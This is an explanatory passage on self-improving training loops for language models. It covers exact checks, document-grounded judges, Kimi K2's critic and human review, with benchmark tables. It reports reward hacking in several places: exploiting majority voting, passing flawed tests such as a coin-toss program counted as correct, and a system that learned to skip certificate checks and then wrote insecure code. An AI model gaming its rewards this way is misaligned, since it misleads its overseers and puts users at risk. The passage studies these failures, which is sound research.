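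The loop began with a single example program that returns its input unchanged. The table gives average scores on human-written tests that did not appear in this training.

| Starting model | Code before (%) | Code after (%) | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
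| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's overall average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 selected examples, reached 48.6. Larger Qwen models gained more, which suggests the loop relied on abilities the models already had. "Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage, and the models had already learned from a lot of human-written code and mathematics. The 7B model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, but an ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 37.0, so some of the gain may come from learning how to respond to test questions.

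Later systems also use an outside check to decide what is correct. In *SAGE* (2026), a model acting as critic scores questions and plans, but an external verifier checks whether answers are right. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model proposes an answer by voting, and a proof determines whether it is correct. This is meant to prevent the reward hacking seen with majority voting. *JURY-RL* notes that comparing answers to differently worded versions of a question usually only delays reward hacking, because the same shortcut eventually spreads to all the versions.

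### When self-play runs out of things to learn

An exact check does not guarantee a useful supply of tasks. Absolute Zero was among the methods whose performance eventually declined in the 15-round runs described earlier. One possible explanation comes from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play improves a model only while each round produces more structure that the model can learn. They measure this learnable structure with epiplexity.

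Setting a task can be much easier than solving it. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but may take years to recover them from the product. A weak proposer can therefore set tasks for a stronger solver and check its answers. The proposer has to adjust the difficulty as the solver improves, because the solver has nothing left to learn if the primes are too small, and if they are too large, it never succeeds and the products look like random numbers.

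Liu and colleagues list three requirements for lasting improvement:

- The proposer and the verifier must improve along with the solver, so that the tasks remain hard enough and the verdicts remain reliable.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more time to reason, or it will be unable to absorb the more complex material.
- The loop must look for outside information that suits its current abilities, for example by searching for documents about the questions it keeps getting wrong.

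They tested parts of this on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Tasks from stronger proposers had higher epiplexity, and induction tasks had much more than deduction or abduction tasks. Giving the solver more parameters first raised the measured epiplexity and then lowered it, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. Over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity rose and fell sharply instead of growing, the solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks became repetitive.

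These experiments support the explanation of the problem better than the proposed solution, because Liu and colleagues did not run a loop that met all three requirements. They also acknowledge that their method for keeping the roles in step currently works only where answers are easy to check.

### When the check is wrong

An exact check tests only what is written into it. If the tests for a sorting program contain no repeated numbers, a program that sorts but also deletes duplicates will pass. Absolute Zero's induction tasks guard against one form of this by hiding half of the examples, so the solver can't pass by memorising the ones it sees. Its check for randomness is weaker, because a program that returns the result of a coin toss will give the same result in two runs half the time, and the loop then treats that result as the correct answer.

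Checks can also reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, 2025) adds an appeals step in which a small language model estimates, during training, how often this happens. The step improves performance, but it also means that training again relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flawed test environment can have lasting effects. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, some coding tasks used self-signed certificates, which do not reliably prove a website's identity. The system learned to tell its agent to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Here the flaw was stored in written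 instructions, but training on the same rewards could put a similar habit into the weights.

Developers can test a reward much as they test software. *Reward Engine* (2026) tries the reward on counterexamples before using it. After someone repairs a fault, the system reruns the earlier cases to check that the repair has not broken anything. The reward stays fixed while it is in use. These tests catch the faults that someone thought to test for, but a policy under training may find others.

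### Kimi K2's critic

Another approach uses tasks with verifiable answers to keep a judge accurate on work that can't be checked exactly. According to Kimi's own page on Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, K2 acts as its own critic for work such as research reports. During training, K2 also attempts problems with verifiable answers, and the results continually update the critic.

*Kimi K2*, Nain's summary of the method, explains that the critic first learned from public and in-house preference data. The critic compares K2's responses in pairs using written criteria, some from human annotators. The outside information therefore includes human preferences and standards as well as the results of the exact checks. Training puts this information into the critic's weights, and the critic's rankings carry it into the policy's weights.

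The exact checks can stop the critic from becoming a worse judge of mathematics or code as the policy changes. They may also teach it to look for errors more carefully in general. But a critic could become more accurate about equations and still prefer essays that are too long. K2's overall performance cannot show whether the checks improve the critic's judgment outside mathematics and code, because K2's training included much else.

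### Documents

A document can give the judge facts that the models didn't already know. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses documents this way for tasks with no single correct answer. It starts with three copies of the same model. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A solver receives the task without the article and searches for information. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the article, writes a list of criteria and decides whether the solver's answer meets each one.

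For example, the article might describe a bridge, and the task might be to explain why its construction ran into trouble. The judge may never have heard of the bridge, but it can read the causes in the article and check whether the answer mentions them. Kwan and colleagues express this condition as $I(\mathcal G;d\mid q)>0$, which means that the criteria $\mathcal G$ contain information from the document $d$ that the solver could not infer from the task $q$ alone.

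The challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets half of the criteria. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The last column gives scores for the same starting models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts instead.

| Starting model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
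| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

In this experiment, training with a judge no stronger than the starting policy matched training on curated prompts. All three models were still improving when the experiment ended, but the last round added the least. The first round also taught them the format for searching, so part of that round's gain may not reflect better research or writing.

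The solver can still search during the tests, so part of what it stores in its weights is a skill rather than the documents' contents. To see which skills had improved, Kwan and colleagues had one version of the solver search and another write the answers. On questions that require several connected facts, better searching added 3.6 points and better use of the evidence added 0.9. On simpler factual questions, better searching added 0.6 points and better use of the evidence added 2.7.

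The gains depended on several safeguards. Without checks on task quality, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the article, and Qwen3's score fell to 37.4 by the third round, below its starting score of 37.7. Without a length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers and the score fell to 32.8. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the challenger after the first round, the next two rounds added 0.8 points instead of 3.4, because the tasks had become too easy.

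The judge's ability to write criteria mattered more than its ability to apply them. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the criteria with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average by 2.8 points, whereas changing the grader's size changed it by at most 0.7. The smaller model's criteria often left out the article's specific facts, so almost any answer on the topic could pass. These experiments did not test the effect of errors in the articles, but if an article is wrong, the judge will reward answers that repeat its mistakes.

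### Experiments and users

Some facts are not in any document, and someone has to discover them. gwern's example is a claim that a drug would raise the survival rate of a group of cancer patients by ten percentage points. A model can work out what would follow if the claim were true, but only a trial can show whether it is.

Robots are a clear example of how hard such information can be to collect. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that learned to grasp objects from tens of thousands of real attempts. Each attempt shows whether a movement worked, and training uses these outcomes to adjust the robot's controller. But every attempt takes time and wears out the hardware, and someone may have to put the objects back. Sensors also make mistakes, and if one records a failed grasp as a success, training reinforces the movement that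 failed.

Luo and colleagues cite evidence that adding data from a robot's own practice often brings modest gains that level off or even reverse. The robot may keep repeating grasps it already performs well, much like a proposer that sets easy tasks.

Users can also report outcomes, such as whether a washing machine works after they followed the model's repair advice. Developers can use these reports as a reward or to correct the judge. A thumbs-up given before the user has tried the repair is much weaker evidence that the advice was right, and training on it may favour answers that merely sound helpful. The outcome of advice about a career or an illness may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

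### Asking a person the right question

gwern's remedy for the lack of new data was to have the model decide which facts it most needs. The model builds a large tree of arguments, with a level of confidence for each claim, and works out what would follow from the claims it is unsure about. It then finds the unknown premise whose answer would change its conclusions the most and asks a person about it. Developers train the model on the answer and on the arguments that depend on it, and the model builds a new tree from there.

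Suppose ten conclusions are all true if premise X is true and all false if it is not. The model gives X a probability of 50%, so on average it gets five of the ten right. A person then tells the model whether X is true, which supplies one bit of information. The model can now work through the ten arguments and get every conclusion right. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the model's uncertainty about all ten conclusions came from the one bit that the person supplied.

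A good question is one whose answer the model is unsure of and many of its other conclusions depend on. If the model were already 95% sure of X, it would expect to get 9.5 of the ten conclusions right, so asking would add only half a conclusion. Asking about a premise that affects only one conclusion would add just as much if the model gave that premise even odds. gwern imagined such a system asking people questions that seem absurd, such as who would win a fight between a box of nails and a bowl of jelly, because the answers would settle many other things for the model.

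The method also spreads mistakes. If the person is wrong about X, all ten conclusions will be wrong. If the model has misunderstood how a conclusion depends on X, it will draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct answer. The hardest case is a false premise that the model is sure of, because the model has no reason to ask about it. Liu and colleagues likewise regard recognising what a model doesn't know as a major unsolved problem for any system that seeks information.

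Existing systems use a simpler rule and ask people about cases the models cannot settle. DeepSeekMath-V2's pipeline could send unresolved proofs to mathematicians. Before the team automated the labelling, they showed human graders the faults repeated analyses had found, so the graders did not have to search for them from scratch.

*VERGE* (2026) shows that few cases may need human review. It extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from doctors' notes and has one model check another's claims. Of 4,033 claims, 367 went back for revision and 61, or 1.5%, went to human reviewers, nearly all because the models kept changing the label. *VERGE* does not train on the reviewers' answers, but another system could. This way of choosing claims for review would miss a mistake on which the models agree.

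*VeriFine* (2026) repeatedly corrects its judge while training a policy to reason about physical situations. Each improved policy reveals new mistakes in the judge's verdicts, which the system uses to refine the judge before the next round. The correlation between the main judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85. The policy scored 67.7 on reasoning when a fixed version of the judge chose its training examples, compared with 64.0 when they were chosen at random.

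A third model can also settle disagreements between two others. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) compares its judge's verdicts with those of a stronger model from another family, and a third model resolves their disagreements without being shown which model gave which verdict. The comparison showed that the judge wrongly penalised 39% of clean answers on criteria that deduct points for particular errors, so the developers gave these criteria little weight. Using a third model costs less than asking experts, but it cannot correct a mistake that all three models share.

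### Essays and advice

An essay or a piece of advice usually contains some claims that a judge can check and some choices that it can only assess. The sources help with different parts:

| Source | What it can help to settle | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Whether the policy can write a better draft | Which draft is better |
| More time, tools or a critic | Errors of fact, arithmetic and consistency | What matters to the reader |
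| Exact checks | Calculations, code and word limits | Nearly everything else |
| Documents | Whether claims match the source and omit key facts | Whether the source is right, and what to emphasise |
| Experiments and users | Whether the advice worked | Why it worked, and for whom else it would |
| Selected questions to people | The cases that people have judged | How to apply those judgements to new cases |

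Lists of criteria make open-ended work easier to grade, but someone still has to choose the criteria. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes this point about medical dialogue. A judge trained on medical records, conversations and written standards learns its values from those human sources, even if no person grades the final answers.

The judge may not need to be perfect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors in the reward. Its final evaluation uses stronger language models as judges and, as the paper acknowledges, could miss biases they share with the weaker judges. The experiments on exploited judges show that the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors.

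Skills learned on tasks with exact answers can transfer to other tasks of that kind. Absolute Zero trained its two main 7-billion-parameter models only on code, yet their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on selected coding problems. The difference is partly due to starting points, because four of those six began from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which was already much better at mathematics. The two that began from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still well short of 15.2. Programs can check answers in both code and mathematics, so these results give little evidence about transfer to tasks such as essay writing.

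SCOPE offers the closest evidence on open-ended work. Training on document-based tasks raised all three models' creative-writing scores by 3.5 to 5.4 points, while training on curated prompts lowered two models' scores. Kwan and colleagues see this as transfer to a different kind of task. But SCOPE's tasks included writing and planning, and another language model graded the results. The gains were also largest for research and scholarly questions, at 11.1 points on average, and smallest for general help to users, at 3.0.

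SCOPE's judge checked answers against documents rather than exact solutions, so these results do not test the hope behind K2's critic, that a judge trained on problems with known answers can also judge open-ended writing. To test that, researchers would need to train a judge only on such problems, use it to train a model to write essays, and have people compare the essays without knowing which model wrote them.
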